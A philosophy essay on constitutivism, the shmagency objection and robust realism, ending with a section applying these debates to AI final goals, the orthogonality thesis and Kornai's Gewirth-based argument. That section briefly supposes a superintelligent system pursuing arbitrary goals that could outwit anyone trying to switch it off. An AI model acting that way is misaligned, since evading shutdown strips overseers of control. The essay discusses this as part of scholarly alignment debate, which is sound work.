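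The other step is from oneself to other people. My future self is me and other people are not, and Bukoski objects that Smith has not shown why this difference doesn't matter. Lindeman thinks Smith can appeal to how agents depend on one another. I might need help from anyone, and even an ideal agent cannot know the future. To be sure I don't undermine myself by failing someone I will need, I must therefore want to help everyone and interfere with no one.

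The people I help may later use their abilities against me. Lindeman mentions this problem in a note and says that Smith must explain why it does not count. The problem seems more serious than her brief mention suggests. Her argument gives weight to every possible way in which I might come to need someone, however unlikely, and it is hard to see why it should not give equal weight to every possible way in which someone might harm me. If it did, an ideal agent would have as much cause to hinder strangers as to help them. Lindeman calls her defence limited and is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

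Enoch makes a more general criticism in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, where he says that Smith cannot answer the question "why we should care about the function of agency". He adds that nobody who takes this question seriously should be satisfied with the reply that this is simply what "reason" means.

Lindeman replies that Smith has to show only that the function of agency explains reasons that everyone has, not that people must care about that function. She also denies that he is offering a linguistic solution to a substantial problem. An analysis can be more than a remark about words. A child who asks why a bachelor uncle has no wife may learn only what "bachelor" means, but if Smith's three links correctly describe what people are talking about when they talk about reasons, the sister learns something about her subject from them.

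Enoch's question is harder to dismiss when it is applied to the third link. Burglars are another of Smith's goodness-fixing kinds, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. The woman could have a counterpart who was ideal as a burglar, but nobody thinks that this counterpart's desires determine what she has reason to do. Smith needs to show that being ideal as an agent is different. Lindeman's point about luck begins to answer this, since people use the capacities of an agent, not those of a burglar, to work out what is desirable. But the point supports only the desires a person needs to judge well.

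### Good deliberation and the jewel thief

Paakkunainen's own explanation has two steps, and the first connects reasons with good deliberation. A reason is a consideration that someone deliberating well would take into account, and deliberating well includes acting on decisive reasons. The woman deciding whether to get up, for example, would be deliberating badly if she considered the weather but ignored her promise. Many philosophers who are not constitutivists accept this step, although Smith rejects it.

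In the first step, "good" means good without qualification, not good of a kind. In the second step, which is the controversial one, Paakkunainen proposes that deliberating well in this sense is the same as deliberating well as an agent. If both steps are correct, a consideration is a reason exactly when someone who deliberated well as an agent would take it into account.

Even a perfect match between facts about agency and facts about reasons could have several explanations. Agents might be built to detect reasons that exist independently of them, as tracking views hold. Paakkunainen also mentions a deity who might have arranged for agency and reasons to fit each other. But she thinks that if constitutivists could say what good agency is without mentioning reasons, the best explanation of the match would be that reasons are defined in terms of agency.

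She tests the second step with the example of a jewel thief. Deliberating well as a jewel thief presumably means giving weight to the guard's tea break and the thickness of the glass, and none to what the necklace means to its owner. This is not the same as deliberating well, because people do not generally have reason to be moved by what moves a skilled thief. Constitutivists have to explain why there is no similar gap between deliberating well as an agent and deliberating well.

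Paakkunainen suggests that constitutivists look for evidence connecting good agency with reasons. They would develop an account of agency on independent grounds, work out what deliberating well as an agent involves, and compare the results with our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. The deliberation of a good jewel thief clearly doesn't match those judgements. If a good agent gave the right weight to the right considerations in case after case, the agreement would be unlikely to be an accident. But it would count as evidence only if the account had not been adjusted to produce it.

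This is a reasonable method, but the existing theories may have trouble with it. Dreier's instrumental rule has independent support, but it allows the man who enjoys torture to deliberate perfectly well. Korsgaard's account fits ordinary moral judgement much better, but critics suspect she built morality into agency from the start. Smith tries to avoid both problems by starting with Hume's modest account and adding only what coherence requires, so it matters a great deal whether he can get from concern for oneself to concern for others.

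### Whether reasons are too different

Even a perfect match would not persuade everyone. Enoch suspects that normative facts are "just too different" from other facts. If he is right, that difference would explain why being a reason is an exception to the lesson about red things. A tomato's redness and the way it reflects light are both properties of its surface, so it is not very surprising that one explains the other. It may seem much more surprising that facts about how agents work could make anything count in favour of getting out of bed.

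A realist also has less to explain about the match than it may seem. Enoch already accepts that two actions cannot differ only in whether they are wrong, so he expects normative facts to vary with ordinary ones, but he does not infer that normative facts are just ordinary facts. A realist could explain why good agents care about the right things by saying that this is what makes them good agents.

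But the realist could not give this reply if constitutivists had described good agency without mentioning reasons. The realist would then have to explain why a standard that did not depend on reasons agreed with them so closely. So the doubt should weaken as the constitutivist's explanation improves. At present the doubt is an impression about what such an explanation could achieve, and it counts against every attempt to explain reasons in other terms, including the theory that they come from desires. Those who share it will find Smith's links unconvincing wherever normative facts first appear, even if they can't say what is wrong with the links.

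### Norms that seem to belong to someone else

A correct explanation might also describe a reason that people could not recognise as their own. In *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, Tenenbaum (2019) thinks that arguments from the inescapability of agency answer some versions of Enoch's objection but leave people alienated from the moral norms they are supposed to follow. He argues that constitutivists have no adequate account of how the norms of agency relate to the particular ends people pursue. He credits the name of this alienation objection to Ferrero but develops it somewhat differently.

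The woman's ends this morning include sleeping, being a good friend and perhaps getting lunch in return for her help. If the aim of agency is one more end, it competes with these, and she may wonder why it should take priority. If she is supposed to help her friend in order to achieve that aim, the friend becomes a means to something she never thought she was doing.

Tenenbaum's solution is to read Kant as a formalist. For Kant, a principle that depended on wanting some particular object could not be a law for everyone, so the moral law has to concern the form of people's principles rather than give them a further aim. In roughly the same way, a speaker can follow the rules of English without pursuing good grammar as an aim beyond what she wants to say. If moral norms relate to people's ends in this way, the woman does not have to choose between caring about her friend and acting well as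 an agent. Tenenbaum concludes that constitutivism is best understood as a result of formalism.

This would remove the competition between ends, but the more the norms of agency concern only the form of what people do, the harder it is to see how they could forbid anyone to stay in bed. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2023) regards avoiding alienation as the purpose of the Kantian project, which is meant to explain the "grip" that normative facts have on people. But Samuel also identifies two problems for the project: determinate normative facts cannot be derived from agency, and an individualistic picture of agency cannot account for the social side of morality. Samuel proposes a social conception of agency to address the second.

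Smith's theory does fairly well here. The ideal agent wants to help other people for its own sake, so the woman can get up for her friend's sake and still act as her ideal counterpart would wish. But if Lindeman's reconstruction is right, the ideal agent has this desire only because she might need somebody's help one day, and the alienation returns in the explanation of the desire. The sister can perhaps accept this explanation, but it could alienate the woman from her motive if she thought about it while carrying boxes.

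### Reading standards off a kind

Smith and Paakkunainen both begin with what makes someone good as an agent. Aristotle started similarly, by asking what the function of a human being is, and held that a good human being performs it well. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that every form of constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism. On this view, any theory that derives the authority of morality from an intrinsic feature of agency has an Aristotelian structure.

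Katsafanas had denied this because he thought Aristotelians could not explain why moral judgements move people to act. The usual test case is David Brink's amoralist, who agrees that something is right but does not see why he should care. The paper's example is Leo, who agrees with everything an excellent charity does but turns its collectors away. Constitutivists answer that Leo, as an agent, cannot help aiming at what they identify as good action. The paper argues that if this sort of answer works against Enoch, Aristotelians can give it too.

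The argument is conditional, so it does not show that either group can answer Enoch. It may also give Aristotelians a new problem. Someone who is told that good human beings keep their promises can ask what reason she has to be good as a human being, just as Enoch asks what reason she has to be good as an agent. But Aristotelians could also use Paakkunainen's argument about red things to deny that they need a prior reason to be good human beings.

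Another question is how anyone knows what a good agent is like. In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2026) challenges theories that ground standards of excellence and defect for human agents in the nature of human agency. She argues that common negative assumptions about disability, and the fact that many disabilities are invisible to other people, distort philosophers' picture of human agency and hide the possibility that some disabled ways of being an agent are compatible with excellence.

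Paakkunainen's main case is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A theorist who thinks a good agent makes a plan in the morning and sticks to it will probably count a person with ADHD as a defective agent. But that person may work in bursts, change course when something more important comes up, and get a great deal done. It is a substantial question whether this is a worse way of being an agent or only a less familiar one, and the theorist may have answered it without noticing. Paakkunainen thinks philosophers may be able to avoid such distortions, but only if they examine both their assumptions and the particular ways disabled people act.

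The challenge is about knowledge, so it does not show that agency has no standards. But it raises a problem for the method Paakkunainen recommended in 2018, which is to compare an independent account of agency with our firmest judgements about reasons and treat their agreement as evidence. If the same assumptions about disability have influenced both, they may agree for that reason alone.

She also raises the possibility that there are several forms of agency. If each had its own standards, the reasons that came from them might differ, and constitutivists could no longer assume that reasons derived from one form would bind everyone. Smith might reply that all agents have to know the world and realise their desires in it, but people can do that in very different ways.

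### What is left of Enoch's demand

Paakkunainen imagines Enoch complaining that Smith ignores the objection while building his theory and then uses the theory to answer it. Her analogy with red things is meant to show that Smith is entitled to do this. It succeeds if the objection is only that he has not supplied a reason to be an agent, because nobody has to find such a reason before trying to derive other reasons.

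Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that people confuse two ways of escaping a norm. In the first, the norm stops applying. A chess player who ought to move her queen, but leaves to take a phone call and never returns, breaks no rule of chess, because the rule applied to her only while she was playing. In the second, the norm still applies but has no real force, as may be true of a rule of etiquette against wearing flip-flops to dinner. Hanson thinks that once these are separated, Enoch's objection is "significantly deflated" in the case of morality.

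The distinction helps with the engineer, whose reasons would end when her agency does but might be good until then. It leaves open whether the norms of agency have force while they apply, which is what the sister wants explained. Hanson also holds that constitutivism is compatible with robust realism, but she defines constitutivism as the view that certain norms apply to people because of an activity they are engaged in. A realist can accept that view without accepting that agency makes considerations reasons, which a realist must deny.

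So the demand for a reason to be an agent can be dropped, but a similar one remains. Paakkunainen admits in a note that the worry about the jewel thief is very similar to the worries behind Enoch's objection. Smith's third link raises the same difficulty, because he has to explain why the ideal that matters is that of an agent. Constitutivists had to explain this anyway, and neither Smith nor Paakkunainen has yet given an explanation that a critic would have to accept. Smith's derivation is the more complete. Its weakest step is the one from protecting one's own capacities to protecting other people's, and the woman's reason to keep her promise depends on it.

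## Whether robust realism answers the normative question

Suppose the woman in bed gives up on constitutivism and asks a robust realist why she must help her friend move. The realist tells her that her promise is a reason to go, and that this is a fact regardless of what she wants or what agents are like. She can still ask why that fact should get her out of bed. If the realist can't answer her any better than the constitutivist could, Enoch's objection gives constitutivists little reason to become robust realists.

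### Korsgaard's complaint

Korsgaard thinks that realists have no answer. In *The Sources of Normativity* she says that a person can keep asking "why?" about one norm after another, and that the realist stops the questioning "by fiat", declaring that some things are normative in themselves. This may satisfy people who never doubted their obligations, but people ask the normative question when they have lost confidence in them, and Korsgaard thinks that realism only expresses the confidence they have lost. *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains her charge as the claim that realists presuppose objective standards without justifying them, and so fail to explain the authority of morality.

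Kant made a similar complaint about rationalists such as Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who held that reason perceives moral truths that exist before anyone reasons about them. On John Rawls's reading, Kant objected that such truths could guide only people who already wanted to do what was rational. Enoch's objection to constitutivism has much the same form, except that he says the standards of agency depend on a further reason rather than a desire.

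A realist might add a further normative fact, that people ought to act on normative facts. Korsgaard thinks this would not help, because if the woman can't see why the fact about her promise should affect what she does, she will have the same trouble with the further fact.

Realists often reply that Korsgaard confuses having a reason with being moved by one. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) gives the example of someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice gave him a reason not to jump, but it did not move him because he didn't know about it. Similarly, the woman's promise can be a reason for her to go even if thinking about it does not move her.

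That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a reason must always move people, but Korsgaard's question was about authority. The woman might already be putting her shoes on and still want to know what justifies her in going. T. M. Scanlon's realist view is called Reasons Fundamentalism. According to the review of his *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he too distinguishes why people's beliefs about reasons motivate them from why people *must* be motivated, and he takes the second question to be Korsgaard's. Dreier's chapter *Can Reasons Fundamentalism Answer the Normative Question?* (2015) takes up the challenge to Scanlon's view.

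### Someone who follows shmeasons

Constitutivists can also answer Enoch's shmagent with a case of their own, a man who is an agent by any definition but is indifferent to reasons. He follows "shmeasons", which are just like reasons except that a promise stops counting at the next sunrise. (Leffler's Martians also had "shmeasons", but he thought theirs differed from reasons only in name.) The man promised on Thursday to help with the same house move, so on Saturday he has most reason to go but most shmeason to stay in bed.

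Suppose a man stays in bed when he has a reason to go somewhere. The realist points out this reason, and he agrees but replies, "Call it a reason, if you like, but why should I follow reasons rather than shmeasons?" He can ask this without being mistaken about any of the facts that the realist believes in.

Tristram McPherson's *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2010) raises a difficulty of this kind for Scanlon. Scanlon holds that each domain of thought, such as mathematics or reasons for action, has its own standards, which determine which claims in the domain are true. In one of his examples, a driver will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel, and the danger counts in favour of turning it. Scanlon thinks that people who ask what makes this so, and will not accept an answer that mentions reasons, are "simply confused", in the words of a review of his book in The New York Review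 of Books. But shmeasons could form a domain too, and claims about them would be true by the standards of that domain. McPherson argues that Scanlon has at best shifted the focus of metaphysical enquiry. The new focus may be the question of why one domain should matter more than another.

Scanlon could reply that this question lies outside every domain and so isn't a real question, much as Ferrero dismissed the question of why one should be an agent when it is asked from outside agency. Enoch cannot easily say the same, because he and McPherson refuse to let Scanlon dismiss such questions as external in *What Do You Mean "This Isn't the Question"?* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2017). This is consistent with how Enoch treated constitutivists, but it means he owes the man who follows shmeasons an answer.

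### Whether the question answers itself

Enoch's most promising answer is that someone who asks "Why do what I have most reason to do?" is asking for a reason she already has. Suppose the woman agrees that her promise counts decisively in favour of going, and then asks what counts in favour of going. The answer is her promise, and it is hard to see what else she could want to know.

Understanding the question "Why do what agency requires?" doesn't seem to be enough to answer it. The woman can understand that breaking her promise would be a bad exercise of agency and still sensibly wonder whether she has any reason to keep it. Enoch therefore seems to have found a difference between constitutivism and robust realism.

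A constitutivist could reply that a question may seem open only because people don't know enough. Before chemists discovered what water was, someone could sensibly have asked whether a glass of water contained any hydrogen. If being a reason just is being something that a good agent would respond to, then the answer to "Why do what agency requires?" likewise follows from what a reason is, although people need a theory to see this.

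Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, discusses this sort of definition, which explains what a thing is and not merely what a word means. Chemists could check their definition of water by passing a current through it and collecting the hydrogen and oxygen. Lau notes that philosophers have no agreed method for checking such definitions. So the constitutivist's reply is legitimate, but it doesn't support constitutivism. Constitutivists can use it only after they have shown on other grounds that reasons come from agency.

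However, this difference helps realists less than they might hope. The answer to "Why do what I have most reason to do?" follows from the meaning of the word "reason", which everyone is entitled to use. Constitutivists and philosophers who trace all reasons to desires can also tell the woman that if she has most reason to go, she has a reason to go. Robust realists add that her reason is irreducible and independent of her attitudes, but that does not help answer her question.

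Saying that "Why do what I have most reason to do?" answers itself will not help with the man who follows shmeasons either. He can say the same of "Why do what I have most shmeason to do?", because his promise expired at dawn, and that is a decisive shmeason for staying in bed.

### Communities with rival concepts

Matti Eklund turned this difficulty into a general challenge in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and restates it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). He imagines a community that uses the word "ought" to guide action, as we do, but whose word picks out different actions. He writes their concept as "ought*". In an extreme case that Lau describes, our word "right" applies to whatever produces the most utility, and theirs to whatever produces the most disutility.

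Members of each community may know everything about what they ought, or ought*, to do. Neither community has made a mistake, because they are talking about different things. We may find their behaviour abhorrent, but they can react the same way to ours. If we tell them that people ought to do what they ought to do, they can reply that people ought* to do what they ought* to do, and both statements are true. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he borrows from McPherson.

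Eklund thinks the symmetry threatens what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some actions over others. Ardent realists have to say that one set of concepts is privileged. He does not think it refutes what he calls mere realism, which holds only that there are objective truths about what people ought to do. A mere realist can accept that there are also objective truths about what people ought* to do.

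It is hard to say what this privilege could be. If the privileged concepts are the ones that people ought to use, the other community can say that theirs are the ones that people ought* to use. An ardent realist could instead define privilege as some property, described without normative words. But then someone deciding which concepts to live by could reasonably ask why that property should matter to her, and a rival could propose a different one.

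Enoch probably has to be an ardent realist. He asked constitutivists what makes the standards of agency special, so he can hardly be content to say that "ought" describes one set of facts and "ought*" another. But if he says that our standards are special because they give people reasons, the other community can say that theirs are special* because they give people reasons*. His answer then seems open to the objection he made to constitutivists, that defenders of any rival standards could say the same.

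One response is to deny that the other community is possible. Perhaps any word that people use as we use "ought" must pick out the same actions, so one of the two communities is wrong about which actions those are. Eklund finds it mysterious how a word's use could have this effect. He also thinks the problem would return with communities whose concepts play somewhat different roles from ours. Lau, for example, imagines a concept similar to blame that goes with different feelings and behaviour. Lau also argues that even if humans could use no other concepts, that would not make ours privileged. A capricious god might have arranged things that way, and nobody would think its whims gave our concepts authority. Enoch should agree, since he says the same about people who cannot help being agents.

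Other philosophers think that ardent realists have better replies. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that tying the reference of normative words so closely to their use would do nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund without it. In a review of Eklund's book, also called *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), Matt Bedke recommends that ardent realists start from how people experience normativity, as guidance that has authority in itself. Someone lying in bed can experience a promise this way. But members of the other community might have the same experience when they think about what they ought* to do, and then no one could use the experience to determine which concepts to trust.

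Constitutivists may have an advantage here. Members of both communities make decisions, so if making decisions has a constitutive aim, they share that aim, and it might favour one set of concepts. Lau suggests that an ardent realist's best strategy may be to borrow this idea, but sees several problems with it. Enoch's objection would apply to the borrowed aim. Philosophers also disagree about what the aim is (Lau lists six proposals), and it is unclear why a special status among concepts should have anything to do with, say, understanding oneself. Enoch himself could not borrow the idea without giving up his objection. A constitutivist can at least use it to point to something both communities share, but she still has to explain why either should care about it.

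### Knowing what one ought to do

In *Good as Usual*, Timothy Williamson argues that there are mind-independent normative truths and that people know many of them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) agrees that this sort of realism may well be true, but he thinks no such truth could settle what to do, even for someone who knows it.

Suppose that someone can save five people only by killing one, and that she ought to do it. Suppose also that she ought-twin not to do it, where "ought-twin" is Clarke-Doane's name for a rival property. She knows both facts and still has to decide whether to kill. Clarke-Doane grants that killing is what she has most reason to do, and that it is rational and good, but sparing the one person is what she has most reason-twin to do, and it is rational-twin and good-twin. She wonders whether to be guided by what she ought to do,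 and not because she is confused or weak-willed.

Realists could answer that "ought" marks a real division in the world, as "gold" does, while "ought-twin" is an artificial category like "gold or bought on a Tuesday". Clarke-Doane cites Enoch and McPherson's article in connection with this reply. He rejects it using Eklund's example of two communities that apply the word "tasty" to different foods. If one community's word turned out to refer to foods containing a particular chemical element, it might mark a deeper division in nature, but nobody would conclude that this community had better taste. If marking a real division is itself a normative matter, that will have a twin too. Realists could also deny that twin properties exist, but Clarke-Doane thinks people could still ask whether to be guided by the normative ones.

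A realist might say instead that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If it is a fact that such knowledge settles the question, there is also a fact about what "settles-twins" it. If it is not a fact, what settles the question is something like a commitment or an intention rather than further knowledge.

He gives a similar reply to constitutivists, who might say that agency requires anyone who knows she ought to do something to intend to do it. He points out that "agency-twin" requires anyone who knows she ought-twin to do something to intend to do that instead. The argument therefore applies to any view on which claims about what people ought to do state facts, whether the facts are irreducible or are about agency.

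Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists escape this problem. They hold that deciding what one ought to do is deciding what to do. People decide what to do by forming an intention, and since nobody can both kill the person and spare him, the intention settles the question. Silverstein recommended expressivism, a non-cognitivist view, to some constitutivists for other reasons, and those who adopted it might escape too. But they would not have shown that reality favours one choice, and Eklund argues that expressivism does not help to show this.

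Lau objects that facts settle deliberation all the time. When someone who craves ice cream learns that there is some in the freezer, she stops deliberating and goes to get it. Similarly, when a virtuous person learns that some action is right, she stops deliberating and does it. But the facts settle the matter for these people because of what they already want. As Lau points out, an ardent realist who relied on such cases would make the authority of normative facts depend partly on people's ends.

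It may also be unfair to fault a theory for not making a decision. A train timetable isn't defective because a traveller who has read it still has to choose a train. Eklund suspects that once people know what they ought and ought* to do, there may be no further question of fact. If he is right, Clarke-Doane hasn't found a question that realists fail to answer. But realists have usually expected normative facts to offer more than a timetable does. Clarke-Doane quotes Enoch as saying that normative facts are for "deliberating and deciding what to do", and Enoch's main argument for believing in them depends on this role.

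### Enoch's argument from deliberation

*Taking Morality Seriously* contains two arguments for realism. The one about the friends who disagree over ice cream and over eating meat is aimed at theories that treat moral judgements as mere preferences. Enoch accepts that it does not count against constitutivists, because they appeal to responses that all agents necessarily share. His case for preferring robust realism to constitutivism therefore has to rest on the other argument, which is about deliberation. It goes roughly like this:

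1. Deliberating about what to do is a project that people cannot rationally give up.
2. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to this project.
3. If something is indispensable to a project that people cannot rationally give up, they are justified in believing that it exists.
4. So people are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch supports the second premise by describing what deliberation is like. Someone who takes one of two identical tins from a shelf just picks, but the woman in bed is trying to find out what to do, and she thinks she could get it wrong. Enoch says this is very like trying to answer an ordinary factual question. Learning that she wants to sleep doesn't settle her question, because she is wondering whether to do what she wants.

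Needing something is usually poor evidence that it exists, so the third premise may sound like wishful thinking. Enoch defends it by comparing deliberation with science. Physicists believe in electrons because they cannot explain their results without them. Enoch asks why, if people may believe in whatever they need in order to explain the world, they may not also believe in whatever they need in order to decide what to do.

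Constitutivists may be surprised that the first premise relies on something people cannot give up, since Enoch would not let them rely on the inescapability of agency. His positions are consistent because he is arguing about what people are justified in believing, not about where norms get their authority, and he says that giving up deliberation would be irrational, not just impossible. But a constitutivist can ask why it would be irrational and try to explain this by what it is to be an agent, while Enoch seems to need another irreducible fact.

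O'Hagan denies that the experience of deliberating justifies belief in irreducibly normative truths, and argues that constitutivists can respect the practice of moral deliberation without them. The woman in bed seems to need an answer that doesn't depend on her present opinion. Smith's theory provides one, because she can be wrong about what her ideal counterpart would want. Korsgaard's does too, because she can reason badly about whether her principle could be a law for everyone. She can't tell from deliberating whether the answer holds because of an irreducible fact or because of facts about agency, just as she can't tell from drinking water that it contains hydrogen.

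O'Hagan seems to be right about this. Enoch could reply that an answer that came from agency would not be good enough, because the woman could still ask why she should care what agency requires. But then he would be using the shmagency objection to support the second premise. The argument from deliberation would count against constitutivism only if the shmagency objection already did, so it cannot give the realist independent support.

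Clarke-Doane suggests that people may not need normative knowledge to deliberate. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help. She doesn't also have to know that helping would be good, and Bernard Williams would say that checking this was "one thought too many". Enoch can fairly answer that if she treats the child's danger as decisive, she already takes it to be a reason, but this doesn't show that she takes it to be an irreducible one. Enoch writes that if deliberation could do without irreducibly normative truths, and denying that morality is objective had no objectionable moral consequences, he would no longer care whether robust realism was true.

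### Where each side may stop

Lau observes that every argument has to start somewhere, and someone who sincerely thinks cruelty is a virtue may share no starting point with anyone who wants to persuade him otherwise. Lau describes a "satisfied" ardent realist, who believes that our normative concepts are privileged but has stopped trying to show this from a neutral standpoint. Lau finds this position reasonable and compares it to continuing to believe in the external world without refuting the sceptic.

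A constitutivist can be satisfied in the same way, believing that the standards of agency give people reasons while admitting that she has nothing to say to a shmagent who is indifferent to them. If the realist doesn't have to persuade someone who follows shmeasons, the constitutivist doesn't have to persuade the shmagent. So neither theory has an advantage in answering a determined doubter.

This matters most to philosophers who promised such an answer. Korsgaard criticised realists for ending justification by fiat, so having to stop as well is a bigger problem for her than for them. According to *Constructivism in Metaethics*, some of her critics think she tacitly assumes a realist premise about the value of humanity. If they are right, she stops at the same kind of fact as the realist. Katsafanas also promised to answer the doubter. Enoch did not, but an ardent realist does promise that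 reality will settle which concepts people should live by. Eklund's challenge undermines that promise in much the same way.

The theories still differ in what they leave unexplained. Robust realists end their explanation with a fact about reasons, such as the fact that the woman's promise counts in favour of going. They don't have to explain how that fact gives her a reason, because it is the fact that she has one. Constitutivists end theirs with a fact about what agency is, so they still have to explain how that fact gives her a reason.

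But realists avoid the problem only because they do not try to explain why anything is a reason. They also have to accept irreducible normative facts and explain how people could know about them. Realism might be worth accepting despite these drawbacks if every attempt to explain reasons in other terms failed. The shmagency objection could help show this, but only by ruling out constitutivist explanations.

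The woman in bed is easier to answer than the man who follows shmeasons, because she already cares about reasons and half believes that her promise is one. The realist can tell her that it is one, and that nothing further makes it one. That may be enough to get her up if she trusts the realist and was only worried that her obligation might be an illusion. But if she wanted to know why a promise should bind her at all, the realist has nothing to add. She would do better to go back to the constitutivist, who offers an explanation, though it may be wrong.

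## What follows for the final goals of an artificial agent

If the norms of agency bind everyone who acts, they should bind a machine that acts. Some people find this reassuring because they expect a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be a rational agent, and the norms of rational agency to keep it from devoting itself to something monstrous or absurd. The orthogonality thesis implies that nobody can count on those norms to prevent this.

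### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible.

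He allows some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from the thesis that even a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning is not guaranteed to have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

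Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this from rationality in a richer sense, using Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Monday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might be a very skilled planner either way.

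He treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a system could still reason perfectly about means while lacking "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper". Constitutivists can therefore make any claim about fully rational agents without contradicting him, as long as they accept that a system that is not fully rational could be just as capable.

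### An argument from agency

A constitutivist argument against the thesis would go like this:

1. Rational agency carries a norm, which applies to every rational agent because of what rational agency is.
2. A superintelligent system would be a rational agent.
3. So the norm applies to it.
4. A norm that applies to a system will shape its final goals.
5. So a superintelligent system could not have just any final goal.

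Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, defends an argument of nearly this form about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. His norm is Gewirth's moral principle, which requires agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth tried to derive this principle from the nature of action. He starts from someone who acts for a purpose and so regards that purpose as good. She needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so she must claim a right to them. But she must then accept that everyone else who acts for purposes has the same right. Kornai thinks any AGI would meet the conditions of this argument simply by being an AGI.

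He wants a guarantee that holds however clever a machine is and whatever it is trying to maximise. He hopes to bind machines to ethical principles "the same way" that they are bound by the impossibility of squaring the circle with ruler and compass. If Gewirth's argument is free of errors, he writes, it will override the orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to understand it.

Researchers have since checked Gewirth's argument by computer. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes it in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying proofs. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the software exposed some minor problems in the reasoning, which the researchers fixed.

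The principle follows from the premises, but the proof cannot establish that those premises are true of a particular machine, which might pursue its purposes without regarding them as good. Unlike a theorem of geometry, a norm is also something people can violate, and they violate one another's rights every day. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, notes that moral agents can break moral laws but not physical ones. Kornai concedes much of this. Someone who rejects a sound argument contradicts himself, but Kornai calls the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and observes that people often live with it. One of his examples is a person who eats a slice of cheesecake knowing that she shouldn't.

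### Capable systems that are not agents

The first two steps of the argument are in tension because of Tiffany's dilemma about thin and thick agency. If being a rational agent requires only skilful planning, a superintelligent system is certainly one, but the norm may not forbid much. Samuel reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a theory of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. If being an agent requires more, the norm might forbid turning people into paperclips, but a superintelligent system might be a shmagent rather than an agent.

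Ferrero denied that a shmagent could sincerely ask for reasons, and Silverstein denied that it could have any. Neither point supports the second step, because a shmagent only has to be possible and very capable to be a counterexample. Even if both philosophers are right, it might be able to buy a steelworks and outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. The orthogonality thesis can therefore be true even if constitutivism is true of every agent. Bostrom uses the word "agents", but he explicitly includes systems so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs and desires.

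A constitutivist could refuse to call such a system intelligent. Wright and Sparks (2023) come close to this in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They respond to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises building machines to pursue fixed objectives because people are bad at specifying exactly what they want. Russell would instead build machines that remain uncertain about human objectives and try to learn them. Wright and Sparks think he should go further, because people sometimes want things that are not good. They want machines to respond to normative reasons when adopting ends, and they write that a machine that does not do what there is good normative reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine".

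This may be good advice to designers, but it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky considers a system that can build Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star and capture its energy. Redefining "intelligence" to exclude this system would not change what it did or how powerful it was. Wright and Sparks can accept this. They doubt that building machines that ignore good reasons would count as progress in AI, which is a worry only if people can build such machines. They also don't say that machines should be autonomous in Kant's sense, and they allow that machines may never be capable of it.

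Several writers on existing AI separate capability from agency. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that the AI systems of the time were highly sophisticated but lacked genuine agency, partly because they worked within objectives that people had programmed. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as rational only in the narrow sense that they achieve specified goals efficiently. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* places current systems in a "no-man's land" because they are powerful and goal-directed but not clearly able to govern themselves. If these writers are right, a system could become more capable without becoming an agent in the constitutivist's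 sense.

Kornai similarly distinguishes agents from instruments. On his view, something that goes through the same steps as an agent but hasn't voluntarily chosen its goal is an instrument, and its creator is responsible for what it does. We then know whom to blame if an instrument does harm, but Gewirth's argument was supposed to prevent the harm, and it doesn't apply to instruments.

### Applying to someone and moving someone

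Even if a superintelligent system is an agent and the norm applies to it, the fourth step is still doubtful, because a norm can apply to an agent who doesn't follow it. A speed limit applies even to a driver who is going much too fast, and knowing how late he is would help more in predicting his speed than knowing the limit. Norms with real authority can also fail to predict behavior. The woman who promised to help her friend move house may accept that she has decisive reason to go, and then fall asleep again.

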